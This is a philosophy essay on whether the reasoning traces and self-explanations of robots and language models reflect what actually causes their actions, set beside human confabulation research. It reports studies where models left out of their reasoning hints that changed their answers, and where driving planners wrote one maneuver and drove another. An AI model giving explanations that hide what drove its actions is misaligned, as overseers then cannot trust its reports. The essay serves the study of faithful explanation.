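Research on how people explain robot behavior suggests that those who work with robots can't hear the difference between mimicry and real reasons, so asking them wouldn't tell us which one a robot's explanations are.

Much of it uses a framework from the psychologist Bertram Malle. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the framework as separating reasons from mere causes and from the background to someone's reasons. "Because he was cold" gives a nurse's reason for fetching a blanket, while "because she trained on a geriatric ward" gives background to that reason. People can also state a reason with or without a mental verb, as in "because she thought he was cold" or "because he was cold".

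Maartje de Graaf and Malle applied this to robots. They first looked for behaviors that people judge the same way whether a human or a robot performs them. Without that match, people might explain a robot's behavior differently simply because they find it more surprising. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes the design. Participants read descriptions of behaviors and judged how desirable, intentional and surprising each one was. One described a robot nurse looking after a sick boy. Each participant judged only humans or only robots, so nobody could compare the two directly. Only some behaviors got similar ratings for humans and robots.

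De Graaf and Malle (2019) analyzed explanations that people gave in their own words. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite the study as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for humans. So people may already be ready to say that a silent robot brought a man a blanket because it thought he was cold. If the robot gives the same explanation, it only repeats what they were already inclined to think.

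Talking this way also doesn't commit anyone to the view that robots have minds. A chess player can say that the computer wants to trade queens without having any opinion about whether it has a mind. Datteri (2025) points out in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that few experiments have set out to study whether people believe robots have minds, and that de Graaf and Malle's was not explicitly designed to find out.

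People can credit a robot with particular thoughts well beyond its abilities. Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen percent of them explained what Pepper did next by saying that it believed the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf think robots arguably lack a working ability to represent other people's beliefs. Even so, participants who credited Pepper with this suspicion were less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a bargaining task.

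Listeners don't believe every explanation a robot gives. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch studied reactions to a person or robot that offered a cookie together with two dollars and justified the offer by saying they had eaten cookies with friends. People found this justification implausible from a robot but not from a human, so they were evidently checking it against what they believe robots do. Such a check would lead them to doubt a robot that claimed to have eaten cookies, but not the blanket robot, since people know that a machine can measure temperature.

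People also seem to expect few reasons from robots. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) examined the explanations people expect robots to give. Most of the human-like explanations cited what the robot perceived, wanted or thought. Very few cited a choice, and only two mentioned something else the robot could have done. A robot could meet these expectations without indicating that it had weighed one consideration against another.

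Thellman and de Graaf recommend that robots explain their intentional actions in terms of beliefs and desires, because people find such explanations easier to understand. They also want the explanations to fit how the robot actually behaves. But a robot designed this way may still say "I thought he was cold" because its designers chose that wording to suit the visitor.

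## Do the words guide the movements?

A nurse knows that Mr Osei is cold, and she takes a blanket to room 4. His being cold is a good reason to go there, but she may have gone because she had left her phone in the room, and taken the blanket so that nobody would ask. In his 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it *because* of that reason. He argued that this "because" is causal, so the reason has to be among the causes of the action. He took a reason to be a want together with a belief, rather than a fact such as Mr Osei's being cold, but on either view having a reason is different from acting because of it.

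A robot can have the same gap. The blanket robot writes "Mr Osei is cold", Mr Osei really is cold, and the robot goes to room 4. This could all happen even if the sentence had no effect on the wheels. The skeptic's premise is that narration adds only a further output. If changing the words changes where a robot goes, the premise is false of that robot.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the blanket robot chooses its own deliveries using bedside thermometers. It writes "Mr Osei is cold" and sets off for room 4. To find out whether his being cold made a difference, we can rerun the scene, changing only the thermometer reading to show that he is warm. Then we compare the robot's words and route with those from the first run.

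| What the robot writes now | Where it goes now | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Not that he is cold | Not to room 4 | His temperature affects both the words and the route |
| Not that he is cold | To room 4 | His temperature affects the words, but something else determines the route |
| That he is cold | Not to room 4 | His temperature affects the route, but the words are a stock phrase |
| That he is cold | To room 4 | His temperature affects neither |

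If the robot still goes to room 4, that is evidence that the patient's being cold wasn't the cause, but it isn't proof. A nurse who brings a patient a blanket because he is cold might have gone to his room anyway, because a doctor had asked her to check on him at noon. The robot could also have a second reason to go, such as a standing order for room 4. With a robot, we can at least delete that order and repeat the test.

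A change in both the words and the route also doesn't prove that the words guide the movements. A thermostat can have a display that shows the temperature and a switch that turns on the heating. When the room gets colder, the number changes and the heating comes on, but covering the display wouldn't affect the heating. The bedside reading might likewise reach the robot's words and its wheels by separate paths. To find out whether the words affect the movements, we have to change only the words and leave Mr Osei and his thermometer as they are.

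### What it takes for a trace to be faithful

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance at the task. A robot might perform better with a reasoning trace that misdescribes how it chose its movements. It might also follow its trace and perform badly, for instance by wrongly writing "Mr Osei is in room 5" and then going there.

An equation makes their strongest kind of faithfulness precise. It concerns what happens when someone overwrites part of the trace. As before, $o$ is the observation and $a$ the action, and $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are now the steps of the trace. For every step $k$ and every replacement $z'_k$, the model must satisfy

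$$P\big(a \mid o,\, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1},\, do(z_k = z'_k)\big) = \sum_{z_K} P(z_K \mid z'_k)\,P(a \mid z_K)$$

The "do" means that somebody puts the replacement into the trace instead of waiting for the model to write it. The left side is how likely each action is after this change, with the observation and earlier steps kept the same. The right side is how likely each action should be if the action depends only on the text. The model writes its remaining steps from the replacement onwards, and the last step determines how likely each action is. The sum covers every last step the model might reach, weighted by how likely that step is. The observation appears only on the left, so the equation rules out a direct route from the camera image to the action.

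Suppose someone overwrites "Mr Osei is cold" with "Mr Osei is warm". The blanket robot then continues with "stay at base" 90 percent of the time and "go to room 4" 10 percent of the time. Suppose it also does what its last step says 95 percent of the time, and does the opposite otherwise. It should then go to room 4 with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.14$$

If it actually goes there 60 percent of the time, something other than the text is sending it.

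This standard is very demanding, and a nurse wouldn't meet it. She may go to room 4 because Mr Osei is cold, but she steers around a trolley in the corridor by sight, without putting it into words first. Robots also need to steer by sight. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) points out that one sentence of reasoning usually has to cover many short bursts of movement, so it is only weakly tied to the movement the robot needs at any instant. Language is also a poor way to convey exact positions and forces. To tell whether the robot went to room 4 because of what it wrote, it seems enough to require that changing the stated consideration changes which errand the robot runs, even if the camera still controls how it gets there.

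### Do better words go with better paths?

Foutter and colleagues consider it impractical to train a model directly on the overwriting test, so they mostly measured how well the words match the path, which is easier.

They first compared two versions of the Alpamayo driving models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 samples. An annotator looked at the camera image and both versions' traces, and judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each fit the scene. The researchers also recorded which version's path was closer to the expert's, from side to side and along the road.

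If the words produced the paths, we would expect better words to go with better paths, and to some extent they did. The later version's side-to-side accuracy improved most reliably where the annotator preferred its trace. But its paths also often improved where its trace stayed the same or got worse, including cases where neither version's trace fit the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the connection weak and inconclusive. The comparison could not have settled the question for two reasons. Dividing 200 samples into six categories leaves an average of about 33 in each, and the annotator judged whether the words were true of the road, which doesn't show whether they affected the steering.

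Foutter and colleagues tested their own planner on about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany that were not in its training data. Google's Gemini model checked five things about each output: whether the description fit the image, the justification fit the description, the maneuver fit the justification, the path carried out the maneuver, and the path carried out the justification. An output counted as consistent only if it passed all five checks. The researchers also trained a critic, a smaller model that rates consistency, and used its ratings as an additional reward.

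| Planner | Passes all five checks | Maneuver fits justification | Path fits justification | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 95.1% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| Trained on path error | 43.4% | 95.5% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
| Trained on path error and the critic's ratings | 61.4% | 97.3% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

Even before reinforcement learning, the planner almost always named a maneuver that fit its justification, but its path fit the justification less than half the time. Someone who read only the text would have found it quite coherent.

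Training on path error raised the overall score from 27.7 to 43.4 percent, although it gave no credit for the words. One explanation is that the words had some influence on the path, so training the path also improved the words. A more mundane explanation is that the justifications mostly describe sensible driving, so a planner that learns to drive more sensibly will match them more often, even if it ignores them.

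Adding the critic raised the score to 61.4 percent but made the path error about 4 percent larger. Gemini labeled the examples that the researchers used to train the critic and also did the final scoring, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. This problem is probably limited, because on 100 traces that four people also labeled, Gemini's labels matched the human majority in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the check.

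Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward that was higher when a planner's trace made the planner more confident of the path it had chosen. This did not make the trace fit the path any better. The planner's overall score was 25.0 percent, slightly worse than before any reinforcement learning.

None of these scores shows that the words cause the path, since a planner that ignores its own text could still pass every check. Engineers could also raise the score by adding a filter that selects movements that match the stated plan, without changing how the model generates them.

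### Sixty-six painted hazards

Foutter and colleagues also ran the test with altered scenes. In each of 66 of the German scenes, they used image-generating software to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. They chose hazards that should change both the planner's words and its path. Gemini then compared the planner's output on the original scene with its output on the altered one. The researchers did not tell Gemini what the hazard was, so it had to work that out from the two images.

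The planner trained with the critic did best. It identified the hazard and stated a fitting response in words in 12 scenes (18.2 percent), and its path was a fitting response in 21 (31.8 percent). Gemini judged the words and the path to be consistent with each other and with the hazard in 5 scenes (7.6 percent).

If those five were the only scenes in which both the words and the path responded, the four outcomes came out as follows.

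| Words respond | Path responds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | 7 |
| No | Yes | 16 |
| No | No | 38 |

Five scenes is barely more than we would expect if the words and the path had nothing to do with each other. In that case the expected number is

$$66 \times 0.182 \times 0.318 \approx 3.8$$

or roughly four. If we scattered 12 verbal responses and 21 path responses over 66 scenes at random, they would coincide in five or more scenes about 31 percent of the time. The calculation is only rough, because Gemini scored the alignment of words and path as a separate question instead of counting the scenes in which both had responded. But the result is compatible with a planner whose words guide its path a little, and also with one whose words don't guide it at all.

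The comparison between planners rests on even smaller numbers. Foutter and colleagues report that their planner did 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo on the combined measure, or five scenes against three. None of the planners had seen AI-generated images in training, and the researchers treat the results as a sign of which way the difference between planners runs, not as a measure of how well they drive.

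In one scene with an added cyclist, the planner trained only on path error wrote that it needed to slow down, then sped up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but steered without slowing. Either trace would have misled a passenger who relied on it.

The opposite failure was more common for the best planner. In at least nine scenes, and perhaps 16, its path responded to the hazard but its words didn't. If a car brakes for a cyclist it never mentions, judging it by its trace would underestimate what it responds to.

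### Changing only the words

Editing the trace while leaving the image unchanged can test whether the words affect the steering. Painting a cyclist into the image doesn't isolate that effect, because the new image can affect both the words and the steering directly.

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a robot arm whose model wrote out its reasoning before moving. The model restated the task, wrote a plan, picked the current sub-task, named a direction to move in, and gave the positions of the gripper and the objects. On the hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom into a tall cup, it succeeded 32 percent of the time. The researchers then let a person interrupt once per attempt with a remark in plain English, such as that the cup was tall. ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to take account of the remark, and the robot continued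 from the new version, which stayed fixed for five steps. The success rate rose to 80 percent.

The person deserves much of the credit for this, because they could see what the robot had got wrong. But their remark could affect the arm only through the trace, so the trace must have affected the movements. Two models that write no traces got the same kind of help through changes to their instructions, and they benefited less. Zawalski and colleagues still warn that their model could write a plan and then not follow it, although its traces and actions often matched in practice.

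More recent work also finds that traces can guide a robot's movements. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot's success rate fell by 85.8 percentage points, and a correct trace restored 47.8 of them.

How much the words guide the movements depends on the model. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that correcting mistaken reasoning changed a driving model's behavior in the intended direction, but had only a limited effect on a model that handles objects. Both models write their reasoning before they act, so we can't tell from the order alone whether the words affect the movements.

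In some robots, the words do guide the movements. Zawalski and colleagues' robot arm moved differently when its sentences were different. The skeptic's premise that a robot just pursues its goal and produces matching sentences on the side is therefore false of that arm. It may be close to the truth for other robots, but someone has to edit their words and see whether their movements change to find out.

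### Learning from traces without writing them

Robots often perform better when engineers add reasoning traces, but the improvement may come from training with the traces rather than from using them to act. A model that learns to write down where a carrot is has to learn to find the carrot, and it may keep that ability even if it never writes another trace.

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models in different ways on the same robot demonstrations and traces. They ran 121,500 trials in simulation and 444 on a real robot arm. The table gives average success rates.

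| How the model learned and acted | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without traces | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Learned to write traces before moving, with some left out; wrote none when acting | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Learned to write traces first and to move afterwards; wrote none when acting | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Learned to write traces before moving, and wrote them when acting | 76.6% | 77.5% |

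In simulation, almost all of the benefit came from training on the traces. Success rose by 9.2 points when the model wrote traces out, and by 9.0 points when it had learned from them but acted without writing any. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks were so few and so similar that the model could fully absorb the traces during training.

Writing traces seems to have mattered more on the real arm. The model that wrote them did 17.1 points better than the one that had learned from traces in much the same way but wrote none. Without written traces, the arm more often picked up the wrong object or bumped into things. But another model that wrote no traces while acting still got 18.9 of the 27 points that traces could add. The remaining gap of about 8 points is not much larger than the statistical uncertainty, since each rate has a standard error of about 4 points.

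Chen and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came merely from extra computation, by giving some models meaningless filler to process in place of a trace. In simulation, these models did slightly worse than the ones with no traces, so the content of the traces mattered, at least as something to learn from. But some of the traces their full models wrote contained errors, and the robot succeeded anyway. In those cases, the movement can't have depended much on the part that was wrong.

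So a higher success rate shows that reasoning traces help, but not that a robot's words guide its movements as it acts. A consideration may also play a role when the robot doesn't mention it. A nurse who talked through hundreds of cases as a student may now bring a patient a blanket without saying anything, and still do it because the patient is cold. What the robot learned from its traces might similarly affect its movements without appearing in any text we could read or edit.

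### Traces that name a goal and traces that give a reason

Even when the words guide a robot, they may not contain anything we would call a reason. Many of the traces that Zawalski and colleagues print are about the next goal. In one, the sponge is on the table and the robot needs to reach it first, so the sub-task is to move to the sponge. In another, the robot has grasped the carrot, so the sub-task is to move to the red bowl. These traces are much like SHRDLU's answers, except that they come before the movement and can affect it. If a robot passes the overwriting test with such a trace, the test shows that the trace guides the robot, which SHRDLU's reports did not do, but the trace is still a report of a goal.

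The traces also contain some facts. For example, the red bowl is to the right of the robot, so the robot should move right. The bowl's position favors moving right, given that the robot is to reach the bowl.

Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, found that the kind of content in a trace may matter. They trained a robot model on traces containing plans and object descriptions, and on traces that name the current sub-task. In both cases, the part of the network that produces movements attended little to the text and mostly to the camera image. They suggest this is because such text is redundant. If the model can tell from the image and the instruction that the next step is to grasp the carrot, reading "grasp the carrot" adds nothing.

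They then wrote a different kind of trace, which covers the relevant facts, why they matter at this step, what will follow from them, what change the robot should bring about, what to do next, what to avoid, and how far the task has progressed. When they trained the model on these traces, the movement part's attention to the text rose substantially, especially to the passages that connect the present situation with the intended effect and the action. "Attention" here means the weight that a network gives to each piece of its input. Puthumanaillam and colleagues say that attention doesn't prove that the movements depend on the words.

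At first, the words hardly guided the movements. When the researchers gave the model a trace that conflicted with the right action, its predicted movements changed little. So they replaced about 5 percent of the training traces with ones that contradicted the demonstrated movement, and penalized the model if it still predicted something close to that movement. A second robot model, with a larger language component, already predicted different movements when given conflicting traces, so it didn't need the penalty. The full training method raised the smaller model's success rate on real robots by 82.2 percentage points, though that figure reflects the whole method, not just the wording of the traces.

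Even if narration is mimicry, it can still guide a robot's movements. A vision-language model wrote these traces from recordings of successful demonstrations, inferring why each movement was appropriate. A robot that learns from them is copying explanations, much as the Frogger network did. The Frogger network's sentences had no effect on the frog, but training can make a robot's movements depend on the explanations it has copied.

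Foutter and colleagues give an example that comes closer still to a reason. A fallen tree blocks a car's lane, the next lane is clear, and the line between them is dashed, so the car may cross it. These facts would justify changing lanes for any driver going the same way. If the car's words are faithful, taking away the tree should make it drive straight on. A car that passed this test with many roads and obstacles would be doing more than reporting a goal such as "to change lanes", because "the lane is blocked" is a consideration in favor of changing lanes.

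The blocked lane is still a consideration about means. It favors changing lanes only because the car is trying to get past, and nothing in the trace bears on whether the trip is worth making.

### Davidson's climber

Suppose a robot writes down a consideration that really favors its action, and experiments show that the words caused the action. An example in Davidson's 1973 essay *Freedom to Act* shows why, even then, the robot may not be acting for a reason.

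A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go weak and he lets go. His want and his belief favored letting go, and they caused him to do it. But he didn't let go for that reason, or even on purpose, because they caused the movement by unnerving him.

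Something similar could happen to the blanket robot. It writes "the corridor is blocked", which favors taking the lift. Writing the sentence takes two seconds, during which the lift doors happen to open. The robot's program sends it into any open lift, so it goes in. The sentence favored taking the lift and also caused the robot to take it, by delaying the robot until the doors opened. But the blocked corridor was not its reason for taking the lift. The overwriting test would show this, since an equally long sentence about the weather would have had the same effect.

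Other cases are harder to detect. Suppose training has taught the robot to go to the blanket cupboard whenever the word "cold" appears in its trace. If we overwrite "Mr Osei is cold" with "Mr Osei is warm", the robot stays where it is and seems to pass the test. But it would also fetch a blanket after writing "Mr Osei is no longer cold" or "Mr Osei's soup is cold".

We could look for such triggers by replacing the robot's sentence with many others. Some would keep the meaning but use different words, so the robot's behavior should stay the same, and others would change the meaning while keeping the trigger word. A robot that responded correctly to a long series of these would be responding to something close to the sentence's meaning, which would make a simple trigger much less likely. But Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out in general how a reason has to cause an action. The test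 also wouldn't show whether the robot takes the cold to count in favor of bringing the blanket, since a robot with a fixed rule to bring blankets to cold patients could respond correctly every time.

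## Human confabulation and machine self-reports

People misreport why they act, and they learned from others how to give reasons, yet we don't conclude that they have none. The parity reply is that we should treat robots the same way. Robots sometimes give false explanations of what they did, and they learned how to explain themselves from people. These facts seem to support the skeptic, but on the parity reply they don't show that robots lack reasons.

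Psychologists say people confabulate when they sincerely give a false account of their own reasons. The parity reply depends on people still acting for reasons when they confabulate, so it matters exactly what they get wrong.

### Stockings, a shovel and swapped faces

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. They showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

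In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the relevant pair doubled the average frequency of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 percent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

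Michael Gazzaniga studied epilepsy patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain as a treatment. After this operation, a picture on one side of the visual field reaches only the opposite half of the brain, and in most patients only the left half controls speech. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of a patient known as P.S. and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. They asked him to point to related pictures, and he picked a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had no information about the snow. It was in much the same position as the side module in Alexander's blue-minimizing robot, which could only observe what the robot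 did and guess why.

A group at Lund University later found a way to get such explanations from people with intact brains. They devised it because nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's research, despite its fame, according to *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006). *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the original experiment, in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographed faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught about 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent counting suspicions they voiced later. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some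 praised a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had really chosen lacked.

The researchers call this choice blindness. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, report that the effect persists when experimenters take attention and engagement into account, and that researchers have extended it beyond faces to other kinds of choice.

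### What the participants were wrong about

The stockings experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from the near-total failure they found how often people are wrong in daily life. The effect of position also varies. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several experiments in which people choosing among similar things, such as highlighter pens or chairs, preferred the one in the middle.

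Another criticism is that the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Imagine a shopper who handles the right-hand pair last and finds that it feels softer. Its position explains her choice as oversleeping explains a missed lecture, but the consideration she acted on was the supposed fact that the pair was softer, and she told the interviewer so. She was mistaken about the stockings but not about her motivating reason. The experiment can't show whether she had this thought before she chose or only came up with it when the interviewer asked.

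The choice blindness experiment avoids this problem. Someone who praises the earrings on a face they rejected can't be reporting what drew them to the one they chose. But the experiment shows only that people can invent reasons for choices they didn't make, which leaves open whether they also invent reasons for choices they did make.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that Johansson and colleagues found relatively few systematic differences between the language people used about swapped and unswapped photographs. If people simply remembered their real reasons when the photograph was the one they had chosen, we might expect those explanations to stand out, perhaps by being more specific. The similarity suggests that people construct both kinds of explanation in much the same way, although they could still draw on real memories. In a 2021 experiment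 with a brain-computer interface, participants' reports reflected internal evidence about their decision as well as the feedback they received.

People also seem to report what they are thinking about more reliably than why they did something. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied what people say while they solve problems, separated reports of what someone is already attending to from explanations that need further inference. A nurse in the corridor can probably say accurately that she is thinking about room 4 and a blanket. If a visitor asks why she chose room 4 over room 6, she may have to infer the answer, and she could easily get it wrong.

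The parity reply has support, because P.S. and the people with swapped photographs gave false reasons, yet nobody thinks they were incapable of acting for reasons. But none of this shows that people are wrong about their reasons most of the time.

### Addition and hidden hints

Many talking robots use a language model to generate their speech, so experiments on language models give some idea of how far to trust what the robots say. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

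This is close to what the mimicry argument predicts. The model had been trained on many explanations of addition, and it produced one of those instead of describing its own computation. But it was explaining *how* it got an answer, not what favored giving it. People who catch a ball can't say how they calculated its path either, and that tells us little about whether they had a reason to catch it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare the addition result with choice blindness. They think human introspection is real but largely restricted to slow, step-by-step thinking. They think language models may have a similar limit, though they say this isn't yet well documented.

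Another Anthropic experiment from 2025 bears more directly on reasons. The researchers gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this kind of work, says models acknowledged the hints they used in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

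A professor's opinion is some reason to choose an answer, so a model that leaves it out isn't merely failing to describe its machinery. It is leaving out a consideration that changed what it did. The effect on a listener can be large. Suppose that half of the blanket robot's trips to room 4 happen only because of a standing order, and that the robot mentions the order on 25 percent of those trips and never on the others. If it gives an explanation that doesn't mention the order, the chance that the order sent it there is still

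$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5} \approx 0.43$$

The robot's silence has lowered the chance only from 50 to 43 percent.

The 25 percent is how often a model mentioned something that had influenced it, while the 26 percent is how often people caught a swap. The similar figures therefore don't show that people and models are equally bad at explaining themselves.

### Self-reports that aren't copied from people

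Other experiments suggest that language models can sometimes report on themselves in ways that they couldn't have copied from human explanations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews one in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights, as if the blanket robot had learned to give a patient's room number three times as much weight as their temperature. The researchers then asked the models, in a separate conversation, how much weight they gave to each factor. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't work them out from what people usually prefer. The trained models' answers tracked the weights, while the answers of models without this training had almost no correlation with them (0.10 and −0.01).

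This result counts against the view that a machine's account of its choices can only echo human talk. But the experiment doesn't show that the models were observing how they decided. The training might also have stored a fact about them, such as "I care a lot about room numbers", which they could repeat. Similarly, a person may know they are impatient because their family keeps telling them so.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain their own behavior can describe it better than the explanations they were trained on do, even after that behavior has drifted and nobody has updated the training examples. If a model were only copying its examples, its explanations should be out of date too.

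Other results are less favorable. When researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched another model's. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports experiments in which a simple classifier given only the numerical codes for the words in the prompt did as well as the model, so the model may not have been using any special access to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence for such access mixed.

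*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) points out that a report can also be accurate without depending on the thing it describes. A nurse who always says "because he is cold" will be right whenever that is her reason. To find out whether a report depends on a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the report changes too, as they must with a robot's trace.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern of activity for a particular concept, such as writing in capital letters, to a model's internal activity, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, identified the concept about 20 percent of the time under the most favorable settings. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the model has to report whether and where somebody altered its activity. Only the first piece of its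 answer counts, so it can't work out the answer from what it has already written.

Lindsey also ran something like a choice-blindness experiment. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to answer that it had meant the word and to explain why. The explanation was false, since Lindsey had chosen the word. But the model was evidently checking the word against something internal, which a system that explains itself only by observing its own behavior could not do.

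### Swapping soccer for rugby

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of what a model can report. It mainly examines Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checks the key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the internal patterns that dispose a model to say a given word, whether or not it is about to say it. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activity in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in the text. They calculated how a small change there affects the final layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

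$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The model has a fixed way of turning final-layer activity into a score for every word. Combining this with $J_\ell$ gives, for each word, a pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word at some point. The averaging picks out patterns that have this effect in general, not just in one sentence. The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the model's activity that a few of these patterns can combine to form.

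Researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", the pattern for soccer was strongly active. When the researchers replaced it with an equally strong pattern for rugby, the model said "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials.

Gurnee and colleagues then checked whether any representation of a concept would have worked equally well. They recorded the model's overall activity for each concept and divided it into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7 percent of the total variation, and the part outside it. After scaling both to the same strength, they repeated the swaps. Swaps of the part inside succeeded 59 percent of the time, and swaps of the part outside succeeded 5 percent of the time. When they also stopped the outside part from influencing the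 J-space, its success rate fell to zero.

So at least some of the model's reports depend on an identifiable internal state that the model can also use in reasoning. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appears before it answers, and replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

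Another example shows why this doesn't establish that a model knows why it acts. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The report came from the J-space, but the writing depended on information elsewhere in the network.

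A robot could be divided in the same way. The blanket robot might say "because Mr Osei is cold" because a representation of his being cold is active inside it, while a habit learned in training takes it to room 4. Its answer would honestly report what it was representing but be wrong about why it moved. The experiments on sports and languages test whether a model can report what it is representing, but not whether it can report which of those representations made it act.

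### Evidence that doesn't come from explanations

The parity reply works against the argument that robots have no reasons because their explanations are false. P.S. was wrong about why he chose the shovel, but he still had reasons for much of what he did. However, the reply can't show that robots do have reasons. We never believed that people have reasons just because they explain themselves accurately. We have other evidence, which remains even when an explanation turns out to be false.

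Much of the evidence that people act for reasons comes from what they do when nobody asks them to explain themselves. A shopper choosing stockings would put back a pair with a hole in it. If the store had none left, she might go to another store or wear trousers. A nurse who brings blankets to cold patients likewise adapts when the blankets run out or a patient turns out to have a fever. We can explain what the nurse does by supposing that she treats a patient's being cold as a reason to warm him. Otherwise, we would need a long list of separate habits to explain it.

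A robot could supply evidence of this kind. Researchers could switch off its voice, empty the cupboard, move the patient or raise his temperature, and record what it does. The evidence would be most useful if the situations were unlike any in the robot's training, since otherwise the robot might just be repeating what it had learned. They could also raise objections, including bad ones, because a robot that gives in to every objection isn't weighing any of them. The results so far are modest. Even the best of Foutter and colleagues' driving planners usually failed to change its path appropriately for a painted hazard, and braking for a cyclist shows only that the cyclist affected how it drove.

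Each of us is familiar with acting for a reason, and other people have brains, bodies and upbringings similar to ours. This makes it reasonable to assume that a nurse's reasons work roughly as ours do, even when her behavior would also fit another explanation. We don't have this evidence for a robot that talks like a nurse, because its makers produced the resemblance by training it on what people say.

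However, researchers can examine a robot's internal workings far more easily than a nurse's. Dehaene and colleagues describe swapping a model's internal contents as an experiment neuroscientists can still only dream of. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests using this access to test whether a model's decision and its account of the decision share the same computation. If the same representation of Mr Osei's being cold controlled both the blanket robot's answer and its route, we would have better evidence that the answer was true than we have for most human explanations. We still would not know whether the robot took his being cold to *favor* anything.

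### The equal-opacity argument

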